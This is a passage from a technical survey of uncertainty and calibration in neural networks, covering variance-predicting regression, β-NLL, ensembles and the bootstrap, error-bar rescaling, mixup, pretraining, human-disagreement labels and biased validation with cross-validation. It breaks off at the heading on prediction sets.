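These figures are for new outcomes at the training inputs. Errors are larger at new inputs, where coverage with 60 examples would be roughly a quarter.

If a network fits every training example exactly, the second term of the loss disappears and the first falls without limit as the predicted variance approaches zero. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that this collapse accelerates, because the loss gets steeper as the variance shrinks. They trained several kinds of variance-predicting network on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data. The variances often shrank almost to zero, which made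 the likelihood of the test data extremely low. But the variances often still ranked the predictions in the right order, so much of the error was in their scale, as it is for a classifier whose logits have grown too large.

Regression may be more prone to overconfidence than classification. A two-class network computes a single score, and if that score changes smoothly, confidence must be low near the boundary between the classes. In a network that predicts both a mean and a variance, a smoothly changing mean doesn't limit how small the variance can get.

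### A large variance weakens the training signal

The same loss can also make the predictions themselves worse. Its slope with respect to the mean is

(μ(x) − y) / σ²(x)

so a large predicted variance reduces an example's influence on the mean. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe how this can become a vicious circle. The network fits some regions early and lowers their variance, which increases their influence. In regions it fits badly, the variance rises to match the errors, and the network then learns even less from them.

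They demonstrated this on a sine curve with very little noise. With the usual loss, the network still hadn't fitted the whole curve after 10 million updates, whereas with ordinary squared error it reached the best possible fit in 100,000. The error bars were appropriately wide where the fit was poor, but the network had modelled a learnable pattern as noise.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing slopes. The table shows the size of the slope for two examples whose predicted variance equals their squared error:

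| Example | Error | Variance | Usual loss (β = 0) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Badly fitted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. In a simulation of a robot arm moving objects, this setting reduced the typical prediction error by about 40% and improved the likelihood. It was also more accurate than the usual loss on most of 12 small tabular datasets, but squared error, which gives no variance, was best or tied for best on all 12.

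It is unclear how common the problem is. Jordahn and colleagues didn't see it in their experiments, where networks trained with the usual loss predicted the mean about as accurately as those trained with the alternatives. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon by choosing the epoch with the best validation likelihood. Stopping too soon can't explain the problem on the sine curve, where training ran for 10 million updates, but it may explain some results on real data.

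β-NLL doesn't fix error bars that are too narrow, because the predicted variance still matches the training errors. *From Pixels to Newtons* (2026), which estimates the forces in patients' joints from video, uses β-NLL and still has to correct the scale of its error bars with data from other patients.

### What an ensemble misses

The total variance of a deep ensemble of such networks is the average of the members' predicted variances, which represents data noise, plus the spread of their means, which represents model uncertainty. But the members all train on the same dataset, so its noise can push their predictions up together at some input, and the spread doesn't reflect that error.

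Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, express this as a formula. For M networks, the variance of the averaged prediction is

V_data + V_start / M

V_start is the variance due to random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. V_data is the variance due to noise in the training outcomes. Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces only V_start. In a simulation based on measurements of concrete strength, the estimates were 6.0 for V_data and 6.5 for V_start. The total variance is 12.5 for one network, 7.3 for an average of five and 6.1 for an average of fifty, and it can't fall below 6.0 however many networks are averaged.

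The spread between ensemble members estimates only V_start. With five networks, the usual formula would give a variance of about 5.2 for the concrete data when the correct value is 7.3, so the error bar on the mean would be about 16% too narrow. In a simulation based on Boston house prices, both values are 1.2, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The formula leaves out V_data, but it counts most of V_start even though averaging has removed four fifths of it.

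The missing part matters most when data are scarce. In another simulation, based on protein structures, V_data was the larger of the two when there were fewer than 5,000 training examples. It also shrank more slowly than classical theory predicts, at a rate closer to 1/√n than to 1/n.

An ensemble's error bars are narrower still if they leave out data noise. Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, used only the spread of 16 networks' predictions as the variance, and found that this consistently underestimated the errors. Networks that predicted their own variance had much better calibrated error bars overall, though their results varied a lot between random splits of the data.

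### Retraining on simulated outcomes

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a model's predictions depend on the particular dataset it was trained on. It creates many new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, then fits a model to each. This makes networks less accurate, since each resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In simulations by Sluijterman and colleagues, the typical error of a bootstrap ensemble was often around 20% higher than that of a deep ensemble.

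Their own method, bootstrapped deep ensembles, keeps the original networks for prediction and uses retrained copies only to estimate V_data:

1. Train each network on all the data, and save a copy when 70% of the training is done.
2. Simulate a new outcome for every training input, from a bell curve with the trained network's own mean and variance.
3. Repeat the last 30% of the training from the saved copy, using the simulated outcomes.
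4. Take the average squared difference between the retrained and original predictions as V_data.

Starting from a saved copy makes the network likely to end up near the same solution as before. The difference then reflects the new outcomes, not a new random start.

To test coverage, Sluijterman and colleagues needed to know the true function. They fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) to eight real datasets, treated them as the truth, and simulated 100 datasets from each. For every test input, they counted how often an 80% confidence interval contained the true mean. This table gives the typical distance between that share and 80%, calculated from their scores for four of the eight datasets:

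| Simulated data | Bootstrapped deep ensemble | Deep ensemble | Ordinary bootstrap | Test-time dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 16 points | 29 points | 57 points | 39 points |
| Energy use of buildings | 20 points | 26 points | 61 points | 12 points |
| Robot arm | 9 points | 8 points | 79 points | 71 points |
| Power plant output | 29 points | 35 points | 57 points | 60 points |

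The new method beat the deep ensemble on seven of the eight datasets, all except the robot arm, but its coverage at individual inputs was often far from 80%, mainly because of bias. At some inputs all the networks make the same error, and neither retraining nor averaging reveals it.

The improvement is also smaller for prediction intervals, which have to contain a new outcome and not just the true mean. Most of their width comes from data noise, which both methods estimate the same way. On the concrete data, the new method widened the confidence intervals by 36% but the prediction intervals by only 8%. The new method also takes 30% longer to train and needs twice as many passes through the networks for each prediction.

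The ordinary bootstrap did surprisingly badly. Its intervals for the robot arm almost never contained the true mean, although they were only slightly narrower than the deep ensemble's, so they must have been in the wrong place. The bootstrap can work well on easier problems. When Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020) fitted 1,000 bootstrap networks to a simple curve in *Neural Bootstrapper*, the networks' 95% bands covered the curve about 95% of the time, while the coverage of dropout bands sometimes fell below 70%.

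### When the examples are near copies

The bootstrap assumes that the examples are independent, but they weren't in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025). A neural network interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation can. The study's data were 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene, mostly snapshots from simulations of moving atoms.

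Researchers built four ensembles of 100 networks each, using the bootstrap, dropout, random starts, and copies saved during a single training run. On test snapshots, the bootstrap's uncertainty correlated most strongly with the actual errors, but its error bars were often too narrow, especially for forces. Poor predictions can't be the reason, since the bootstrap ensemble had the lowest force error of the four.

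The bootstrap's error bars are probably too narrow because snapshots from one simulation resemble each other. Suppose 1,000 snapshots consist of 100 groups of ten near copies. They hold about as much information as 100 independent examples, but the bootstrap treats them as 1,000. When it leaves out one snapshot, a near copy usually stays in, so the resampled datasets are too similar. For a simple average, the error bar would be too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Resampling whole groups would avoid this if there are enough of them.

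Kurniawan and colleagues then compressed and stretched the crystals beyond anything in the training data. For diamond, most of the quantum-mechanical energies fell outside the error bars of all four ensembles. As the distortion increased, the uncertainty at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. A graph neural network, a more modern design, was also overconfident on the distorted crystals, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off too. The cause is still unknown. The networks' activation function, which flattens for large inputs, was one possible cause, but it was just as flat for some crystals similar to the training data, where the predictions were good.

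Raising the dropout rate widened the error bars, but at a rate of 80% the network could no longer learn the task and predicted almost the same energy for every crystal size.

### Error bars beyond the known nuclei

Physicists have measured the masses of about 2,400 atomic nuclei and want to predict the masses of many more. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, tested whether a network's error bars can be trusted for these predictions. They replaced the measured masses with ones calculated from two existing nuclear models, so they also had the right answer for nuclei nobody has measured.

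The network's typical error was about 50 keV per particle on the training nuclei and 100 keV on validation nuclei. A constant error bar of 100 keV was reasonable among the known nuclei but clearly too small beyond them. Pastore and Carnini tried three alternatives on the isotopes of calcium and lead:

- Networks saved at 100 points late in training gave bars that grew beyond the known nuclei, but the true values soon fell outside them.
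- Dropout gave bars that contained the true values for only a few isotopes beyond the known ones under one nuclear model, and for more under the other.
- The bootstrap, with 100 networks, gave bars that always contained the true values. They soon reached several hundred keV, too wide to be of use.

Pastore and Carnini describe all three as lower bounds on the extrapolation error. Given the bootstrap's result, this is best read as a warning that the bars omit some sources of error, such as sensitivity to small changes in the inputs, rather than as a finding that all of them were too narrow.

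A simpler test in the same paper shows why the spread between networks can be too small. The networks were trained on points from the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, and networks of this type continue in a straight line beyond 1. Because all 100 bootstrap networks shared this fault, their error bars contained the true curve only up to about x = 1.25. Adding x² as an input made the extrapolation far better, but that required knowing the curve's shape, which the spread doesn't reveal.

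### Rescaling on held-out data

The simplest way to widen error bars resembles temperature scaling. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) proposes multiplying every predicted standard deviation by one number, s, fitted on held-out data. The best value needs no search, according to a formula in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021):

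s² = average of (error² / predicted variance) over the held-out cases

In the example with 100 training examples, s² is 1.5/0.5 = 3. The 95% interval widens from ±1.39 to ±2.40, and its coverage rises from 74% to 95%.

Fitting the width of error bars takes less data than calibrating a classifier, because the error of every numerical prediction helps to set the scale. With 50 independent cases, the fitted width is typically off by about 10%, and a 95% interval that is 10% too narrow still covers about 92% of outcomes. If 50 cases cannot be set aside, cross-validation can supply the errors. *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) uses cross-validation errors to fit a multiplier and an offset for bootstrap error bars.

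Recent results on large problems are good as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) predicts air pressure and friction on car surfaces. The researchers fitted the scale of the error bars on 100 car shapes. For other cars of the same body style, the error bars then contained close to the intended share of true values.

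A single multiplier can't change which predictions have the widest bars. Suppose the predicted variance is 0.5 everywhere, but the actual variance of new errors is 0.5 for half of the cases and 2.5 for the rest. Rescaling sets every variance to 1.5. The 95% intervals then cover about 94% of all cases, which is close to the target, but they cover 99.9% of the easy cases and 87% of the hard ones. Hirschfeld and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted a multiplier and an offset to the variances of molecular predictions. For many methods the multiplier came out close to zero, which gave nearly every molecule the same error bar. The correction also harmed methods that had been well calibrated.

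Another option is to learn the whole variance function from data that was not used to fit the mean. Jordahn and colleagues freeze a trained network and fit simple linear variance predictors to its internal layers. They don't rely on the last layer alone because it may have discarded information that the variance depends on. For example, if an input affects only the amount of noise, a network trained to predict the mean can discard it. On most of their tasks, the method matched or beat networks that had learned mean and variance together and then been rescaled, though β-NLL did better on California house prices. For one molecular property, 200 held-out molecules were enough to fit the variance predictors.

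Correct coverage at each point doesn't guarantee a correct error bar for a total. The drag on a car, for example, adds up forces over its whole surface. If the errors at 10,000 points each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 100 if they are independent, but 10,000 if they are perfectly correlated. Tangsali and colleagues therefore also calculated the drag separately for each member of an ensemble, which preserves whatever correlations between points the ensemble captures.

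Rescaling also can't correct for errors that don't appear in the held-out data. In *Predicting nuclear masses with product-unit networks* (2023), the typical error was 0.36 MeV for nuclei among the known ones and 4.12 MeV for nuclei further away. A constant error bar scaled to the near group would be over 11 times too narrow for the distant group, and a nominal 95% interval would cover about 14% of the distant group's true masses if the errors followed a bell curve. The order of the uncertainties was still useful, since keeping only the distant nuclei with lower predicted uncertainty could reduce the error to 0.39 MeV.

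## Does changing the training data help?

The most direct remedy for overconfidence is more training data, which usually narrows the gap between training and test performance. But labelled examples can be expensive, and for a rare disease there may be no more to collect. Researchers then try to make better use of the examples they have, or start from a network already trained on a different dataset.

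### Altered copies

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its examples. A common recipe for CIFAR images adds a border of 4 pixels, crops the result to a random window of the original size, and mirrors half of the images. There are 81 possible windows and two orientations, so each image has 162 versions. Over 200 passes, the network trains on each version about once instead of on the same picture 200 times.

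Augmenting the training images by shifting and mirroring them makes the training set harder to memorise. The network has to rely on features that are still present after these changes, and those are more likely to appear in new images too. This keeps training accuracy closer to accuracy on new images, which limits how much minimising the loss can raise confidence. Wang recommends augmentation for this reason when a large network has little data.

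But the copies aren't new examples. If the original label is wrong, all 162 versions share the error, and shifted pictures of one dog don't show the model other breeds. An alteration also has to leave the class unchanged. Mirroring works for dogs, for example, but turns a "b" into a "d". Soft augmentation allows for this by lowering the label's probability as the alteration gets stronger. It improved accuracy and calibration when random cropping was the only alteration, but Siedel et al. (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, found less benefit when they combined several kinds of alteration.

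Two recent studies, one medical and one biometric, compare networks trained on the same real images with and without augmentation. In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification* (2026), altering a randomly chosen part of the training images could lower the ECE without much effect on how well the network ranked malignant cases above benign ones. *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people by their veins, reports a lower ECE for methods that alter one image at a time, with two reaching 1.9% and 2.3%. Methods that mix several images all did worse than no augmentation. Neither study compares augmentation with adding real images, so it is unclear how many extra real images would have the same effect.

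### Mixup

Mixup blends pairs of training examples, including their labels:

mixed image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2

mixed label = λ × label 1 + (1 − λ) × label 2

Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image is a dog and the second a wolf. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes 170, and the label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 wolf. The cross-entropy on this example is 0.61 if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, but 1.39 if it gives 0.99, so being nearly certain increases the loss even on the training data.

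Training draws a new λ for each pair from a Beta distribution with a strength setting, α. When α is 1, all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the larger share averages 0.75. This average rises to 0.84 when α is 0.4 and 0.94 when α is 0.1, because most pairs are then barely mixed.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study what this does to calibration. These are their results for an 18-layer ResNet:

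| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

Mild mixup lowered the ECE slightly, and strong mixup made the networks badly underconfident. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists an ECE of 4.7% for what seems to be the same network. Thulasidasan and colleagues report clearer gains for other networks, on ImageNet and on three text datasets.

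When the researchers mixed the images but kept the label of the nearer one, the calibration benefit disappeared, so it seems to come mostly from the softened labels. Mixing still prevented memorisation. Over 1,000 passes through the training data, an ordinary network's training loss fell to zero, while that of the mixup networks stayed well above zero and their ECE didn't rise.

The gain can be much larger when data are scarce. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a single network's ECE was about two thirds lower with mixup than with ordinary augmentation. Both kinds of training used the same real images, so this is a fair comparison. (Averaging several mixup networks can then lower confidence too far, as *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) also found.)

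### When mixing should help

*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case in which the inputs of two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds around the points θ* and −θ*, with spread σ. The classifier computes an estimate θ̂ of θ* by averaging n training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class. It then gives an input x the logit 2θ̂·x/σ².

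Noise makes θ̂ too long, so the logits are too large. When there are many examples and p parameters, the classifier is calibrated only if one multiplies its logits by about

‖θ*‖² / (‖θ*‖² + σ² × p/n)

Training the same classifier on mixed pairs shortens θ̂, which multiplies the logits by almost exactly

(α + 1) / (2α + 1)

Suppose ‖θ*‖ and σ are both 1. With two examples per parameter, the correct multiplier is 0.67, which is what mixup applies when α is 1. With ten examples per parameter, the correct multiplier is 0.91. Mixup with α = 0.1 comes close, at 0.92, but α = 1 makes the classifier underconfident. With a hundred examples per parameter, the correct multiplier is 0.99, so almost no correction is needed.

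The theorems express the same pattern more generally. Some setting of mixup lowers the ECE if the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, but if there are far fewer parameters, any fixed setting raises it once the dataset is large enough. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that mixup with α = 1 lowered the ECE of wide or deep fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but could raise that of small ones.

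They also looked at unlabelled data, which are often plentiful. In pseudo-labelling, a network trained on the labelled examples predicts labels for the rest, and a final network trains on both. In the two-cloud model, this improves calibration when labelled data are scarce but can worsen it when they aren't. The predicted labels always match the classifier's own output, so the clouds look further apart than they are. In their experiments with ResNets, adding mixup in the final step lowered the ECE whether or not pseudo-labelling had helped.

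In this model, however, mixup has the same effect as dividing the logits by a constant (1.5 when α is 1). A temperature fitted on held-out data could do the same, and would adapt to the amount of overconfidence.

### Mixup followed by temperature scaling

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared the two kinds of training before and after temperature scaling. They used four ResNets, four datasets and three values of α. Mixup gave a lower ECE than ordinary training in about 60% of the 48 comparisons before temperature scaling, but a higher one in about 80% afterwards. These are the ECEs before and after for the 50-layer ResNet:

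| Dataset | Ordinary | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.7% → 0.9% | 1.9% → 1.0% | 9.5% → 1.2% | 13.7% → 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 2.2% → 1.1% | 6.3% → 1.2% | 11.5% → 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5% → 2.4% | 6.6% → 1.9% | 3.9% → 2.6% | 7.4% → 2.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5% → 1.2% | 7.5% → 1.3% | 3.9% → 1.5% | 7.4% → 1.7% |

The differences after temperature scaling are small, though mild mixup kept its advantage on CIFAR-100 for all four networks. Nothing in the table suggests that someone who plans to fit a temperature anyway should use mixup for calibration, and its gain in accuracy is a better reason to use it.

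Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. They show that mixup is equivalent to shrinking all images and labels towards their averages and then adding random noise. With equal class sizes, shrinking the labels is the same as label smoothing, with a strength of 0.25 when α is 1, more than twice the usual 0.1. Versions of mixup that softened the labels had a higher ECE after temperature scaling than versions that did not soften them, which matches the earlier objection that label smoothing makes networks harder to calibrate. However, the versions with unsoftened labels were less accurate than mixup.

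Their solution is to blend each pair twice in different proportions. If the network's outputs blend the way the images do, the two results form a pair of equations, and solving them gives separate outputs for the dog and the wolf. The network can then train on the original labels. This improved accuracy and calibration over ordinary mixup.

The evidence is mixed. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports that ordinary networks remained less well calibrated than networks trained with mixup, even after temperature scaling, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, in experiments that included label noise. A network that has memorised wrong labels may be confident on the wrong inputs, which no single temperature can fix. So mixup may be more useful when classes overlap or labels are unreliable.

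Another objection is that blending a photo of a dog with one of a wolf produces something like a double exposure, which a network will rarely receive in use. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that what a network learns about confidence from such images transfers poorly to real ones, and proposes instead generating images of complete objects that combine features of two classes.

### Pretraining on other data

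A pretrained network first learns a task with plenty of data, such as classifying ImageNet photographs, and then trains briefly on the small target dataset. It starts this second stage with many useful features, so it needs to learn less from the few target examples.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, compared WideResNets trained from scratch with ones first pretrained on downsampled ImageNet images. Pretraining lowered the ECE (measured in bins of 100 predictions) from 2.9% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, from 10.3% to 2.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 7.0% to 2.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pretraining on photographs of places worked almost as well for CIFAR-10. The pretraining data for Tiny-ImageNet excluded its 200 classes, so the improvement there did not come from having already trained on them.

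All the networks learned from the same examples of the target task, but the pretrained ones had also learned from over a million other images. The pretrained networks trained on CIFAR for only 10 passes at a low learning rate, while the others trained for 100. Overconfidence usually grows with the number of passes, so part of the gain may come from the shorter training. But a network trained from scratch would lose accuracy if it stopped after 10 passes, so short training is arguably one of the benefits of pretraining.

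The experiment is also weak evidence about small datasets, since CIFAR has 50,000 training images. In a related test, Hendrycks and colleagues cut some CIFAR-100 classes to as few as 25 images, and pretraining lowered the error rate from 69.7% to 37.8%. They didn't report calibration for that test, and although a lower error rate limits how overconfident a network can be, the network can still be overconfident.

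Newer work such as *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) studies the calibration of large pretrained models in general, but a controlled comparison on a few hundred or a few thousand examples still seems to be missing. Bahavan et al. and Xie et al. measured high ECEs after fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution.

### Labels that record disagreement

Most datasets give each example one label, even when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators see a dog in a blurred picture and 30% see a wolf. A majority vote labels this picture, and every picture like it, "dog". A network that learns these labels perfectly will give "dog" a probability of 1, and training on more pictures labelled the same way won't correct this.

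The vote causes this, not the use of single labels. If one randomly chosen annotator labelled each picture, about 30% of such pictures would be labelled "wolf", and over a large dataset the loss would be lowest at 0.7.

To record the disagreement, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, created the CIFAR-10H dataset by collecting 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. They trained eight types of network on 9,000 of these images at a time, with either the official labels or the full distribution of human answers, and tested them on the 50,000 images of the usual training set. The human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. On held-out images, they made the networks much less confident in their wrong answers but only slightly less confident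 in their right ones, a more selective correction than temperature scaling can make.

Peterson and colleagues then checked whether any soft labels would do. They took networks already trained on the 50,000 images and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10H images with different labels. The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out images for two of the networks, measured against the human answers and against the official labels:

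| Labels for fine-tuning | VGG, human | VGG, official | DenseNet, human | DenseNet, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Official labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Average human answers for the class | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Human answers for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Single labels drawn from the human answers | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

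Training on the human answers for each image worked better than training on class averages, so it matters which pictures are ambiguous. Measured against the official labels, the human answers gave no advantage, unlike in the first experiment. That may be because these networks had already trained on 50,000 other images, while the earlier ones had only 9,000 images to train on and so more overfitting to correct.

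Both experiments hold the number of images fixed but not the number of judgments. The same 511,400 judgments could have labelled about half a million images once each. Peterson and colleagues didn't test that alternative, which might well have improved accuracy more.

Patra and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove training examples on which the network's confidence stays low. This produces more high-confidence answers and shortens training. If many of the removed examples are ambiguous, the remaining data contain even less disagreement.

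### Calibrating against a vote

Majority votes cause the same problem in a calibration set. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with two clear groups of points and an ambiguous group on which annotators would split 70 to 30. They trained a small network on the majority labels and fitted a temperature to the same kind of labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution. If the three groups are equally large, a network that is always certain would have an error of 30% on a third of the points, or 10% overall, so the correction brought the trained network close to the worst case.

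In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect on real human judgments. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and another to half of the human distributions, then compared their Brier scores on the other half. The temperature fitted to ordinary labels did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap was only 0.002 to 0.003 for three ResNets on CIFAR-10H, but 0.045 to 0.134 for three language models on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another.

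The large gaps in language are probably also due to the first temperature being fitted on a separate validation set that was easier than the test set. ChaosNLI, the test set, consists of unusually ambiguous examples, on which the models were right only 50% to 75% of the time. In five of the six language cases, the temperature fitted to human distributions also gave a lower ECE against ordinary majority labels. An easier validation set would explain this, but disagreement alone would not. The small gap on CIFAR-10H is therefore a better estimate of the effect of disagreement, though people rarely disagree on that dataset.

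Fixing the calibration set needn't require many annotators. Tao and colleagues found that a temperature fitted to one randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as one fitted to the full distribution of annotations. This method needs no more labels than an ordinary calibration set, provided they are individual annotations and not majority votes. Two of the four benchmarks used simulated medical annotators, so the result still needs testing with real physicians.

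When only the majority-vote labels are available, they propose softening each label according to the network's own confidence. This lowered the ECE against human label distributions by 9% to 77% compared with temperature scaling. The wide range is unsurprising, because a network's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to human uncertainty. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared 29 language models with human annotators and found that the models' uncertainty was related to human disagreement but did not rise steadily with it.

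## Can held-out data guarantee an error rate?

Held-out data can guarantee an upper limit on a network's error rate if the data comes from the same source as the new cases and nobody used it to build the network. The limit is loose when there are few held-out cases. Held-out data can also guarantee how often a set of possible answers contains the right one, but only on average over all inputs.

### The overall error rate

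If a network makes 10 errors on 100 independent test cases, its measured error rate is 10%, but the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for its true rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. At a true rate of 4.9%, 10 or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 17.6%, 10 or fewer errors would be equally rare. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) recommend this interval for proportions close to 0 or 1.

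| Errors | Test cases | 95% interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% |

A network with an average confidence of 95% should make about 5 errors in 100 predictions. If it makes 10, the confidence interval for its error rate still just includes 5%, so even twice the expected number of errors isn't quite enough to show that the network is overconfident.

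The interval is valid only if the network was chosen without looking at the test cases. Suppose someone trains 20 networks, each with a true error rate of 10%, and keeps the one with the fewest errors on 100 validation cases. If the networks make their mistakes independently, the chosen network makes only about 5 errors on average, but its true error rate is still 10%. This bias resembles Efron's optimism, except that noise in the data affects which network is chosen rather than how its weights are fitted. The effect is smaller for real networks because they share many of their mistakes, but it grows with every setting or stopping point tried.

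The simplest solution is a separate test set, used only after the winner has been chosen. Another is to widen the intervals. If each of the 20 networks gets a 99.75% interval, the chance that any of the intervals misses its network's true error rate is at most 5%, and that limit also applies to the winner's interval. If the winner made 5 errors in 100, the upper end of its interval rises from 11% to about 15%.

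### Cross-validation

When labelled data are scarce, setting aside a separate test set leaves less for training. Ten-fold cross-validation instead divides the data into ten parts, trains a network on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test data. Every case is therefore used once to test a network that didn't train on it. The estimated error rate tends to be slightly too high, because the final network can train on all the data rather than nine-tenths of it. The ten training sets also overlap, so the results aren't independent and the exact interval no longer strictly applies.

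Cross-validation has the same problem with selection. If researchers try 20 settings and report the best cross-validated score, that score is too optimistic. Nested cross-validation avoids this with two loops. The outer loop sets aside one part of the data, and the inner loop runs a complete cross-validation on the rest to choose the settings. A network trained with those settings is then tested on the part set aside. With ten folds in each loop and 20 settings, this takes 2,010 training runs, compared with 200 for ordinary cross-validation. It also evaluates the whole procedure rather than one network, since each outer fold may lead to different settings.

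That amount of computation may explain why nested cross-validation is rare. *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas* reviewed 55 papers that make predictions from measurements of tumour scans and found nested cross-validation in only five.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured the bias on simulated data with nothing to learn. Each dataset had two equal classes and 50 features of random noise, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. They selected the features that seemed most useful, tuned a classifier and estimated its accuracy, repeating this 50 times at each sample size from 20 to 1,000.

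Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave estimates close to 50% at every sample size. Ordinary cross-validation gave much higher estimates, especially for small samples, and was still biased with 1,000 cases. The bias arose because Vabalas and colleagues, in this version, selected the features and settings on all the data before dividing it into folds, and not because of cross-validation itself.

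They also tested the two steps separately. When they selected features on all the data but tuned the classifier within the folds, the estimates were significantly above 50% at every sample size. When they selected features within the folds but tuned on all the data, the estimates were too high at 56% of the sample sizes for a support vector machine, a flexible classifier, and at only 2% for logistic regression. Deep networks usually learn their features within each training fold, so they tend to avoid the larger bias. They still need tuning, and a flexible model with many settings probably behaves more like the support vector machine.

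In another simulation, ten of the 50 features carried real information. Unbiased estimates of accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 cases, while ordinary cross-validation often gave 100% with fewer than 60. Smaller studies also tended to report higher accuracy in 55 published studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size in these studies, half of which had 80 participants or fewer. Poor validation is a likely cause, but small studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

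### The .632 bootstrap

The bootstrap can also estimate the error rate, because each resampled dataset leaves out about 36.8% of the cases, and these can serve as test data. Each model trains on only the other 63.2%, so this estimate is usually too pessimistic. Efron's .632 bootstrap therefore mixes in the training error, which is too optimistic:

estimated error = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × error on left-out cases

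The .632 bootstrap works badly for interpolating networks, whose training error is always zero. If the labels are pure noise and the two classes are equally common, the true error is 50%, but the formula gives 31.6%. A later version, the .632+ bootstrap, puts more weight on the left-out cases when the model overfits, and gives the correct 50% in this example.

The newer formula corrects less when the network has learned something. Suppose a network with ten equally common classes makes no training errors and gets 20% of left-out cases wrong. The original formula gives an error rate of 12.6%, and the newer one gives 13.8%. For the newer figure to be right, training on all the distinct cases would have to remove almost a third of the errors. Nested cross-validation seems safer for networks that memorise their training data.

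### Prediction sets

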